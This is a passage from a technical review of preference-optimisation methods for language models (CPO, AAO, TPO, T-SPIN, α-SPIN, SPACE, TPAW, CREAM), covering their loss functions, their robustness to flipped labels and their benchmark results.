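| 10% | 24.9 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

γ-PO came first in every row, but its lead over plain SimPO shrank from 2.1 points on clean labels to 1.6 with 20% flipped. It lost 4.3 points to the noise, SimPO lost 3.8, and SimPO with label smoothing lost 3.0. If γ-PO worked by protecting the policy from wrong labels, its lead should have grown with the noise. Part of the gain on Mistral may come from the average target itself. Sun and colleagues used γ₀ = 0.15 there, while the lowest value in their listed search for SimPO was 0.3.

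### The target that DPO already has

Plain DPO looks as if it had no target margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published in May, argue that the reference model supplies one. Write δ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO margin is then m = β(δ_π − δ_ref), and as β becomes very large,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\to\; \max(0,\; \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\pi)$$

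This is the margin ranking loss from search engine research, with δ_ref as the target. At ordinary values of β, DPO is a softened version of it. If the reference model assigns the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one, δ_ref is negative, and the policy can reach the target while still assigning the rejected response a higher probability.

If δ_ref is −40 and β is 0.1, the margin is already 4 when the policy assigns the two responses equal probability. The weight has by then dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, so the pair's updates become very small before the order changes. This fits Meng and colleagues' observation that, after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

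In a dataset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the reference model disfavoured the chosen response in 45.5% of pairs by more than the reward difference could offset. That figure probably overstates the problem, because δ sums log-probabilities over all tokens. If tokens in both responses have an average log-probability of −1, a chosen response 40 tokens longer than the rejected one has a δ_ref of −40 because of its length alone.

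Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF solution makes every chosen response more likely than the rejected one. Their proof is less convincing than the ranking picture. To show that the objectives differ when a pair breaks this condition, they raise δ_π a little further and note that the DPO loss falls. But with a hard label the loss also falls for pairs that meet the condition, so it falls because the DPO loss has no minimum, not because of the reference model.

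They propose two corrections. Constrained preference optimisation (CPO) adds a reward for preferring the chosen response to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this becomes DPO with the offset

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The offset is large when the reference model assigns the responses low probability. As written, it would be extremely large for any long response, so a working version must rescale the probabilities, perhaps by averaging over tokens. The second correction, E-CPOC, replaces the target δ_ref with a smooth version of max(δ_ref, γ), which keeps the target positive.

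CPO's lead over DPO was larger when the reference model was deliberately made worse. To make it worse, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the remaining pairs with their original labels. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the ordinary reference model, CPO led by only 26.6% to 25.1%.

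They didn't test E-CPOC, but one of their baselines is similar. It raises negative values of δ_ref to zero before applying the DPO loss, which is what E-CPOC does when γ is zero and the smoothing is sharp. That baseline scored 23.9% and CPO scored 34.0% under a newer judge, so removing negative targets is unlikely to be the main source of CPO's gains.

All of these experiments assume that the labels are right and the reference model is wrong. With source labels, the label may be wrong and the reference model right. Swapping the two responses doesn't change CPO's offset, so a reversed pair gets exactly as much extra push as the same pair labelled correctly. E-CPOC is riskier because it pushes hardest where the label and the reference model disagree.

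Suppose the reference model favours the better response in every pair by a δ of 20, with β = 0.1 and γ = 1. A correctly labelled pair has a δ_ref of 20, gets almost no offset and starts with a weight of 0.50. A reversed pair has a δ_ref of −20, gets an offset of 2.1 and starts with a weight of 0.89. At a flip rate of 30%, the net push towards better responses is 0.08, compared with 0.20 under DPO. Above a flip rate of about 36%, the first steps move the model towards the worse responses, which happens under DPO only above 50%. Real reference models don't favour the better response in every pair, but better base models come closer to doing so. Yang and colleagues warn that CPO may amplify biases in the data and suggest a smaller γ when the data are less reliable.

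### Weighting the parts that differ

The distance between two responses also depends on how much text they share. Li and colleagues, who start from the near-cancelling gradients on shared tokens, reduce the weight of those tokens instead of changing the target for the pair. Their method, Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO), looks up each token's vector in the model's embedding layer and compares it, by cosine similarity, with every token in the other response. The highest similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the token's score S. (The formula in the paper rescales each token's similarities separately, which would give every token a score of 1, so the rescaling presumably runs over the whole pair.)

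Two thresholds, a and b, with a above b, divide the tokens:

| Similarity score | Type of token | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| above a | ambiguous | (1 − S)² |
| between b and a | transitional | 1 |
| below b | key | 1 + S |

A token that also occurs in the other response has an S of about 1 and a weight near zero. A small added network sets the thresholds during training. One term of its own loss pushes the weighted representations of the two responses apart, and the other raises the log-probability of the chosen response.

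Li and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback. On Arena-Hard, the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 41.0% with AAO and 26.0% with DPO, and the instruction-tuned version had 42.7% with AAO and 29.6% with DPO. For Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 8.1% with DPO to 13.6% with AAO for the SFT version, and from 17.0% to 24.2% for the instruction-tuned version. Gains on AlpacaEval 2 were smaller, between 2 and 6 points after length control. Random token weights gave the SFT version of Llama a win rate of 25.4%, no better than DPO, so the similarity scores evidently matter. Other weighting curves gave between 24.7% and 38.8%. The part of the added loss that favours the chosen response resembles SFT, so it may account for some of the improvement.

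The embedding layer gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, which is a weakness when meaning depends on word order. "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" contain the same words, so AAO would give nearly every token a weight close to zero, and the model would learn almost nothing from the pair even though it is clear which response is better.

AAO addresses ambiguity from overlap but may worsen ambiguity from style. If one source always uses headings and the other never does, the heading marks have no counterpart in the other response and are likely to keep their full weight or gain more, while the shared factual wording around them loses weight. In a reversed pair, the tokens that keep their weight are those that make the chosen response worse.

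### Where a margin can come from without a judge

In every experiment described above, a person, a classifier or another model had compared or scored the pairs. Source labels don't include the scores needed to calculate Amini and colleagues' offset.

The policy's own gaps require no extra data but add little independent information. With DPO's scores, they are all zero at the start of training and later reflect what the policy has learnt from the same labels. If it has learnt that the chosen response never has bullet points, the pairs with the most bullet points will have the widest gaps, and γ-PO will raise their targets. The reference model's probabilities do not depend on the labels, but they measure a text's familiarity and length more than its quality.

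A developer does know something about the sources. A 72B model probably beats a 0.5B model by more than it beats a 32B one, and a response written to merit 10 out of 10 should be further from one written to merit 3 than from one written to merit 7. The developer could turn this knowledge into offsets by using each source's typical quality in place of a score for each response. For instance, if one source wins 80% of comparisons with another, the offset could be the log-odds of winning, about 1.4.

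Offsets of this kind depend only on which sources produced the chosen and rejected responses, so every pair with the same combination of sources gets the same offset. If a dataset has only one combination, the offset reduces to SimPO's fixed target. If it has several, the largest offset goes to pairs whose chosen response came from the strongest source, even when that response breaks off halfway.

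## The view that a pair needs a third response or a pull toward the base model

A target margin changes how large the gap between two responses should become, but the loss still depends only on that gap. The gap can grow even while both responses become less likely. When the two responses are equally good, or the worse one is labelled as chosen, the gap contains no useful information and nothing else in the loss compensates.

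Some researchers therefore add a fixed reference from outside the pair that still guides training when the pair is misleading. This reference may be a response the developer trusts, an earlier output of the model, or the base model. Most of this work modifies self-play fine-tuning, where the two responses become harder to tell apart with every round.

### A trusted response beside the pair

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, train on three responses per prompt. Besides the chosen and rejected responses there is a trusted or "gold" response, written y* here, which should be better than both. Their method, TPO, minimises

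$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \kappa \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss without a reference model, and the second is ordinary SFT on the trusted response. In the gradient, the SFT term has the same weight κ throughout training, while the pair's weight never exceeds β, however much more probable the rejected response is than the chosen one under the policy.

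In the main experiments, Saeidi and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored four responses to each. They kept 40,000 prompts with three responses half a point apart and used the best of the three as y*. The DPO models were trained on the same data in two stages, first with SFT on the trusted responses and then with preference training on the pairs. With 5,000 prompts, a Llama 3 model scored 51.9% on GSM8K after TPO and 32.9% after DPO. With all 40,000, the scores were 51.2% and 45.1%. TPO's score hardly depended on the amount of data, while the separate SFT stage before DPO had left the model at 28.5% with the smallest dataset. This suggests that much of TPO's lead came from avoiding that stage rather than from learning more from the pairs.

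In a robustness test relevant to wrong labels, Saeidi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the pairs, and then in all of them. With every pair swapped, the DPO model scored zero on both GSM8K and Arena-Hard. TPO's scores also fell but remained usable, which Saeidi and colleagues attribute to the likelihood term on y*.

Reversed preferences alone would not explain a score of zero. DPO was now favouring coherent responses that GPT-4 had rated somewhat lower, and a model that had only learnt to write like them would still solve some school mathematics. The DPO model had probably stopped producing sensible answers, and raising the probability of good text during training is an effective guard against that. The model had also been trained on the trusted responses, but only before it was trained on the pairs.

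The trusted responses stayed clean throughout this test, so it shows that good examples can protect a model from bad comparisons, but not that a third response repairs those comparisons. If every label is reversed, the pair term only does harm, and a developer would do better to train on y* alone.

The trusted response doesn't have to be better than the chosen one. In a further test with 10,000 prompts, Saeidi and colleagues picked triples where GPT-4 had given y* and the chosen response the same score. The GSM8K score fell slightly, from 52.2% to 51.5%, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 6.7% to 8.2%. It seems to matter more that the two responses are different texts. If y* is the chosen response itself, the loss becomes that of contrastive preference optimisation. Saeidi and colleagues found that the chosen response still became less likely under that loss, even though one of the loss's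 two terms is meant to make that response more likely.

This is awkward for self-play data, because the only candidate for a trusted response is the example response, which is already used as the chosen response. A developer would need a second set of examples to use TPO as intended.

### When the two responses coincide

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) has a more specific problem. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, published in January, ask what its loss does when the model succeeds and reproduces the example response y exactly. The two log-ratios are then the same number, and subtracting them gives

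$$\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) = \ell(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

The loss no longer depends on the policy π, so every policy has the same loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that training becomes unstable.

The algebra is right, but it does not establish the conclusion on its own. An identical pair gives a constant loss, which has no gradient, so it cannot change the policy. But a model that has matched the distribution of the examples will rarely reproduce one word for word. The two responses will usually be different draws from the same distribution, and the loss then depends on the policy. If the policy moves the margin between two such draws from 0 to 2, the loss averaged over the two possible labels rises from 0.69 to 1.13. With enough data, the SPIN loss therefore keeps the policy where it is,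 as Chen and colleagues proved.

The problem is that each pair has only one label. When the sources of the two responses match, every pair is tied and its label is random, yet it starts with the full DPO weight of one half. The policy can still lower its training loss by memorising the random labels. Late rounds of self-play therefore amount to training on tied pairs, which fits the irregular scores better than a flat loss would.

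### The initial model's output as a third response

Wang and colleagues respond with T-SPIN, which adds an output of the initial model to each pair. Write y⁺ for the example response, y′ for an output of the current model and y⁰ for an output that the initial model produced once, before the first round. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\log\sigma\left(a\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x)}\right) - b\,\log\sigma\left(a\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi(y^0\mid x)}\right)$$

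The first term trains the policy to prefer the example to the current output. The second trains it to prefer the current output to the old one, and still depends on the policy when y⁺ and y′ are the same. The defaults are a = 1 and b = 0.1, with b = 0 in the first round, when y′ and y⁰ come from the same model.

If the policy gives all three responses the same probability, the first term lowers the probability of y′ with a weight of 0.5 and the second raises it with a weight of 0.05. Once the example's log-probability is 4 higher than that of y′, the first term's weight has dropped to 0.018 and the second term outweighs it. The probability of the initial model's output only ever falls.

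T-SPIN also has no reference model. In SPIN, the next model maximises its score minus a KL penalty for leaving the previous model. Wang and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over responses. If c(x, y) is the score and a the strength of the bonus, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(c(x,y)/a\big)}{\sum_z \exp\big(c(x,z)/a\big)}$$

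Solving for the score gives c = a log π* plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. The score is now the log-probability itself, so training raises the quantity the model uses to generate text. Saeidi and colleagues derive the first term of TPO the same way.

Wang and colleagues present this as a fix for a mismatch between reward and log-probability. In SPIN's second round on Zephyr-7B, nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower log-probability. This can happen because the reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model. Under T-SPIN, the example responses remained more likely than the generated ones on average.

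But the entropy bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution, in which all texts are equally likely, instead of toward a reference model. This is because maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Suppose there are only two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in both the examples and the current model. SPIN's expected loss is lowest when the policy keeps these probabilities. T-SPIN's first term is lowest at 0.5 and 0.5, because each response is chosen over the other equally often. Training stops long before the policy gets near this solution, and T-SPIN's second term changes the solution somewhat. Still, T-SPIN, unlike SPIN, would move the policy away from the example distribution even when the policy already matches it.

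The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat examples and two models from 2023. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks. After SFT on 200,000 examples, Zephyr-7B rose from 38.56 to 42.01 and Mistral-7B rose from 42.51 to 44.17.

| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN without y⁰ | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
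| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

T-SPIN improved in every round on both models, while SPIN's scores rose and fell. On Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN finished 2.85 points ahead of SPIN. The version without the third response beat SPIN by 1.17 points, so the reference-free score accounts for 1.17 points of T-SPIN's lead and the third response for the other 1.68. In a separate comparison, T-SPIN also did better than a version that kept all three responses but put the reference model back.

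Two benchmarks account for 4.3 of the 4.9 points by which Zephyr-7B's average improved. Its score rose from 25.85 to 40.67 on GSM8K and from 2.76 to 31.08 on IFEval. An IFEval score below 3 is very low for a model that has already gone through SFT, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the prompt format.

### A pull toward the base model

Alami and colleagues keep SPIN's pairs but split its KL penalty between two models, with a share α for the previous round's model, π_t, and 1 − α for the base model. Writing out both divergences and collecting the logarithms gives

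$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution and only needs rescaling so that it adds up to 1. After rescaling, the right-hand side is a single KL divergence plus a constant, and the reference model in it is

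$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

This is a geometric mixture of the two models, so the two penalties are equivalent to one penalty with the mixture as its reference. α-SPIN is the DPO loss with that mixture in place of π_t.

Suppose the previous model gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the base model gives them 0.5 each, and α is 0.5. The geometric mixture is then proportional to √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. A geometric mixture averages log-odds, so odds of 4 to 1 in the previous model and 1 to 1 in the base model become 2 to 1 in the mixture. (Averaging the probabilities directly would give 0.65 and 0.35.) The rescaling factor cancels in the DPO loss, just as Z(x) does, so training doesn't require computing it.

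The effect of the pull builds up over rounds. Let s be the shift in log-odds between two responses, relative to the base model, and suppose each round's labels add the same amount g. With the blended reference, the exact solution of each round is

$$s_{t+1} = \alpha\, s_t + g$$

| α | Shift after three rounds | Shift after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SPIN) | 3g | no limit |
| 0.95 | 2.85g | 20g |
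| 0.8 | 2.44g | 5g |
| 0.5 | 1.75g | 2g |

SPIN can drift without limit if the labels keep pushing it in the same direction. Any α below 1 prevents this, though the same table shows a drawback. Alami and colleagues found that with α below 0.8 the model stayed too close to the base model and hardly improved from round to round, so they report results only for α = 0.95. By the formula, that setting removes only 5% of the change over the three rounds they ran.

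A pull this light should make little difference. The comparison of α-SPIN with SPIN on MT-Bench used gemma-2b, a small model, trained with UltraChat examples. The two methods scored about the same in mathematics, coding and information extraction in all rounds. α-SPIN did better on humanities and STEM questions, and its third round had the largest gain in reasoning. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, so each of these differences is based on about ten questions.

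The choice of models used to generate the rejected responses had a clearer effect. SPIN's public code uses the two latest models, although the published algorithm uses only the latest. Alami and colleagues tested both versions on six benchmarks, with α fixed at 0.95. With two models, the average score rose from 46.65 in the first round to 47.60 in the third, and GSM8K rose from 19.33 to 21.23. With one model, the average went from 46.63 to 46.69 and GSM8K stayed near 18. MMLU fell slightly in both versions, from 41.01 to 40.54 with two models and from 41.03 to 40.93 with one.

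Drawing rejected responses from all earlier models brought small further gains in writing, humanities and STEM, with a slight loss in reasoning. The pull toward the base model therefore gave steady progress only when the rejected responses were varied. Alami and colleagues also tried generating the rejected responses from the geometric mixture, so that they matched the reference model in the loss. This requires a separate sampler, because one can't sample from the mixture by mixing the two models token by token. Their sampler made performance worse from the second round on.

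### Keeping the example response likely

Another way to supply a fixed point is to score each response by itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, all six of whom also worked on T-SPIN, turn self-play into a classification task. For each response separately, the model has to decide whether it is an example or a generated text. With equal numbers of both and r(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)), the loss is

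$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(y')\big)$$

This is noise-contrastive estimation, a standard method for learning a distribution by telling its samples apart from noise. The first term falls only when the example becomes more likely than it was under the previous model, and the second only when the generated response becomes less likely.

Two different updates can produce the same gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. In one, the log-ratios change to 1 and −1. In the other, they change to −1 and −3, so both responses become less likely. A loss that depends only on the gap, with λ = 1, is 0.13 in both cases. The SPACE loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.63 after the first update, but only to 1.36 after the second. If the two responses are identical, the SPACE loss is lowest when their log-ratio r is 0, meaning the response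 is as likely as it was under the previous model.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution of a round of SPACE is the example distribution and that a model which has reached it stays there. They suggest a sharper difference from SPIN than these properties support, since SPIN has the same one-round solution at λ = 1 and the same fixed point. SPACE differs in how the model gets there, because it does not let the example response lose probability during training with little penalty.

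The route made a large difference in practice. The table shows averages on ten benchmarks for Mistral-7B, which started at 48.42. Its starting average was 42.51 in the T-SPIN experiments only because two of the ten benchmarks differ, so the averages in the two tables are not comparable.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
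| Self-play with the IPO loss | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| Self-play with the SimPO loss | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

The last SimPO average includes an MMLU-Pro score of 39.40, while the scores in all other rounds are about 30. If 39.40 is a misprint for 29.40, the average is 48.36, and all three losses that use only the gap ended within 0.2 points of the starting model. The reward of the example responses fell during SPIN training and rose during SPACE training.

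Wang and colleagues ran two ablations. Generating three responses per example instead of one raised the average score by 1.07 points in the first round, but this advantage was gone by the third round, and seven responses did no better than three. When they trained for more epochs on the first round's outputs, the score soon levelled off below what fresh outputs gave in the second round. The model therefore benefits from new rejected responses, as Alami and colleagues also found, not just from longer training.

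T-SPIN and SPACE started from the same Mistral-7B scores, so their results can be compared, though neither paper does this. After five rounds, their scores differ by at most 0.6 points on each of GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Winogrande, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. On GSM8K, T-SPIN reached 45.92 and SPACE 46.02. SPACE has no third response and keeps the reference model, so neither of T-SPIN's two changes is necessary for gains of this size. Both methods keep the example response likely, which may explain the gains.

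These experiments are also noisy. Both papers include a SPIN run on Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat examples, but after two rounds one run scored 39.67 on GSM8K and the other 32.85, so differences of a point or two between methods on a single benchmark mean little.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, published in May, combine several fixed points. Their method, TPAW, uses the three most recent models in two roles. All three supply rejected responses, and each also serves as a reference model with its own loss. For reference model j, let P_j(y) be the implicit reward λ log(π(y|x)/π_j(y|x)). The loss for that model is

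$$\mathcal{L}_j = -\log \sigma\big(w_j\,P_j(y^+) - P_j(y')\big), \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} 6 & \text{if } P_j(y^+) \le 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weight w_j rises to 6 whenever the example response is no more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose the implicit rewards are −0.2 for the example and −0.5 for the generated response. In plain DPO the margin is 0.3, and the example is pushed up and the generated response down with a weight of 0.43 each. In TPAW the margin is 6 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = −0.7, so the generated response is pushed down with a weight of 0.67 and the example up with six times that, about 4. A second set of weights favours the reference model with the smallest margin on the pair, which concentrates training where the policy separates the two responses least well.

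Li and colleagues started from SFT versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B and used 50,000 UltraChat examples. They report averages on two sets of six benchmarks, the second harder than the first. After four rounds, Llama averaged 65.77 and 20.84 with TPAW, against 64.88 and 19.60 with SPIN. Qwen's gains over SPIN were smaller, with averages of 57.76 and 14.64 for TPAW against 57.61 and 14.14 for SPIN. DPO on judged UltraFeedback pairs did better than TPAW for Qwen on the easier set (58.55) but worse on the other three averages. Qwen's score on MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning, fell from 6.02 to 4.73, although Li and colleagues claim gains on all 12 benchmarks.

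Li and colleagues ran their ablations on GSM8K, using its training problems as the examples. TPAW raised Qwen's score from 51.25% to 56.94%, while SPIN raised it to 54.59%. Removing the team of earlier models lowered the result most over the four rounds. Removing either set of weights also lowered it, though every reduced version still beat SPIN. The reward for the example response rose and ended above zero when that response had extra weight, but kept falling and stayed negative without it. A team of more than three models did slightly worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the weaker responses of the earliest models.

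### When the fixed point is itself in doubt

T-SPIN ranks the example above the current model's output, and that output above the initial model's, based only on where each response came from. No judge has checked either ranking. The second is correct only if training has improved the model, and T-SPIN's own results show that this varies by task. After one round, Zephyr-7B had improved on four of the ten benchmarks and slipped on five, including MuSR (38.92 to 37.05) and GPQA (28.91 to 28.05). The drops are small, but in the next round the loss ranked the new model's output above the initial model's on every prompt.

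The two labels can also be wrong in the same way. Suppose the examples never use bullet points and the initial model always does. After the first round the model uses fewer, so in the second round its current output has fewer than the initial one, and both terms of the loss reward dropping them. The third response is meant to steady training when the pair gives little information about quality, but here it reinforces the pair's bias.

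TPAW has a related weakness in how it chooses which responses to favour. If a policy has learnt to prefer better answers and a pair is reversed, so that the example is the worse response, the implicit rewards might be −1 for the example and 1 for the generated response. Plain DPO raises the example's likelihood with a weight of 0.88. TPAW uses a weight of about 6 because the example has become less likely, even though a bad example should become less likely. On a correctly labelled pair with the rewards swapped, both methods use a weight of 0.12. The rule can't distinguish a good response that training has suppressed by accident from a poor one that it was right to suppress.

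This may rarely matter on the published data. T-SPIN, SPACE, α-SPIN and the main TPAW experiments all took their examples from UltraChat, whose machine-written dialogues were probably better than what most of these student models could write. On GSM8K the examples are correct solutions, so the rejected response is hardly ever more accurate than the chosen one, although both are correct in many pairs because the model already solves about half of such problems. Li and colleagues accept that the quality of the examples limits their method. A method that makes the example response more likely in absolute terms depends on that quality more than DPO does.

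A pull toward the base model doesn't favour either response, so it avoids this risk, but it reduces useful and harmful changes alike. In the earlier dataset, the labels are right for 85% of factual prompts and 25% of creative ones, so training improves the factual answers and makes the creative writing worse. In the simple account above, α = 0.5 cuts the shift after three rounds from 3g to 1.75g, a reduction of 42%, for both kinds of prompt. The model keeps more of its original skill at creative writing but loses the same share of what it would have learnt about facts. A developer who doesn't know which prompts have the wrong labels has to choose one α for all of them, and the best value depends on how reliable the feedback is.

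## The view that the model can check its own labels

The model may already have some information about which response is better, which a pull toward the base model doesn't use. A language model can often recognise an arithmetic error or an answer that stops halfway, even if it sometimes makes the same mistakes. PLC-DPO uses this knowledge when it treats a low margin as evidence of a flipped label. Other researchers go further and let the model write or reject labels itself, without an outside judge.

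Even a mediocre check could reduce the number of pairs a developer needs. Suppose a source label is right on 70% of pairs, the model's own verdict is also right on 70%, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 58% of pairs (both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%), so the label is right in 84% of the pairs where they agree. By the averaging formula, a developer who keeps only those pairs has to start with 3.6 times as many pairs as with clean labels, compared with 6.25 times without the check. Discarding the other 42% is worthwhile, provided the errors really are independent.

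Most of the evidence comes from self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them, and DPO then trains it with the top-ranked answer as chosen and the bottom-ranked answer as rejected. The model writes both responses, so authorship can't bias the label, but every label depends on the model's judgment.

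### Reading a preference from the model

The most direct method is to show the model its answers and ask it to score them or choose between them. Small models do this badly. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a Llama-3 model that averaged 80.24 on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks after SFT. Two rounds of training on the labels the model gave when prompted lowered the average to 77.17, while the same procedure with labels from the implicit reward raised it to 80.71.

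The implicit reward can be used to compare responses without asking the model which is better. It measures how much more probable a response is under the model after DPO than before, and the response with the higher reward counts as the better one. DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), uses the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO to rank new responses, with a penalty on length. It needs no further labels, but it depends on all the labels from the earlier training, because without that training the two versions of the model would be identical and every implicit reward would be zero.

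Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data*, start from far fewer labels. Their method, now known as Spread Preference Annotation, has three steps:

1. Train the SFT model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback.
2. Have the resulting model write two responses to each new prompt, and choose the one with the higher implicit reward relative to the SFT model.
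3. Train on these pairs with DPO, then repeat the second and third steps with fresh prompts.

Comparing probabilities in the second step is therefore the same operation as reading the implicit reward. The third step softens the labels that look doubtful. If z is 1 for the K% of pairs with the lowest margins and 0 for the rest, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha z)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha z\log\sigma(-m)$$

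This is conservative DPO applied only to the pairs the policy is least confident about. The reference model is the previous round's model, so all margins are zero when a round begins. Any confidence the policy then develops comes from training on the same labels that may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues recognise that a model is poorly placed to find errors in labels that its immediate predecessor wrote. They therefore measure confidence with an imaginary, more strongly trained model. Let h be a model's logits, the scores that it converts into token probabilities. The imaginary model's logits are

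$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\pi - \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

which continues the line from the reference model through the current one. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and only one other token is possible, λ = 1 extrapolates it to 0.69. The result approximates a model trained with a KL penalty 1 + λ times weaker, and costs almost nothing because DPO computes both sets of logits anyway.

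This probably doesn't provide much of a second opinion. For each token, the extrapolated model's log-ratio is (1 + λ) times the current model's log-ratio, minus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying every margin by the same factor does not change which pairs are in the lowest K%. Only the extra term can change the selection, and it comes from the same two models.

The results were nevertheless good for so few labels. The SFT version of Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 7.58% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO on the 2,000 pairs raised it to 9.03%, and the full method raised it to 15.39%, above the 13.2% of Zephyr-7B-β, which used the whole labelled dataset. But the average answer also grew from 901 to 2,884 characters, and the win rate without length control rose much more, from 4.72% to 21.13%. A preference for long answers may have carried over from round to round,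 along with whatever else the model learned from the seed labels.

### How many labels remain necessary

Kim and colleagues describe their 2,000 seed labels as human preferences, but the labels come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores. Their method relies less on an outside judge but still needs one.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) reduces the number of labels further. It combines a small set of labelled pairs with a large pool of single responses, and treats each single response as good if its reward is above a threshold and bad otherwise. With 1% of the UltraFeedback labels, it outperformed other methods that had 10%.

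A separate small model can also do the labelling. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (March 2026) weights each pair by the small model's confidence in its label. The method did better with 20% of the human labels than DPO did with all of them. A separate annotator has an advantage over a self-rewarding model because training the policy doesn't change the annotator.

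### Agreement between successive models

CREAM treats disagreement between successive versions of a model as a sign that the labels are noisy. The versions should often rank two equally good answers differently, but they should agree when one answer is clearly better.

For each prompt, the model writes five responses, and the current and previous models rank them by implicit reward. Five responses form ten pairs. The consistency rate C is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, so C is 0.8 if they agree on eight. (The paper computes it from Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank correlation, as C = (τ + 1)/2.) CREAM then trains on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses with

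$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CREAM}} = -\,C\log\sigma(m) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is again conservative DPO, with 1 − C as the flip rate. CREAM averages C over all prompts, so it softens every label in a round equally, even where the two models agree completely. Wang and colleagues also tried giving each prompt its own C. After two rounds, that version averaged 82.24 and the standard one 83.37. They attribute the difference to the lower variance of an average. Disagreement between the models was evidently better for estimating the noise in the whole dataset than for identifying which labels were wrong.

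The method did keep Llama-3 from deteriorating. The table shows average scores by round of preference training, from the same starting score of 80.24.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

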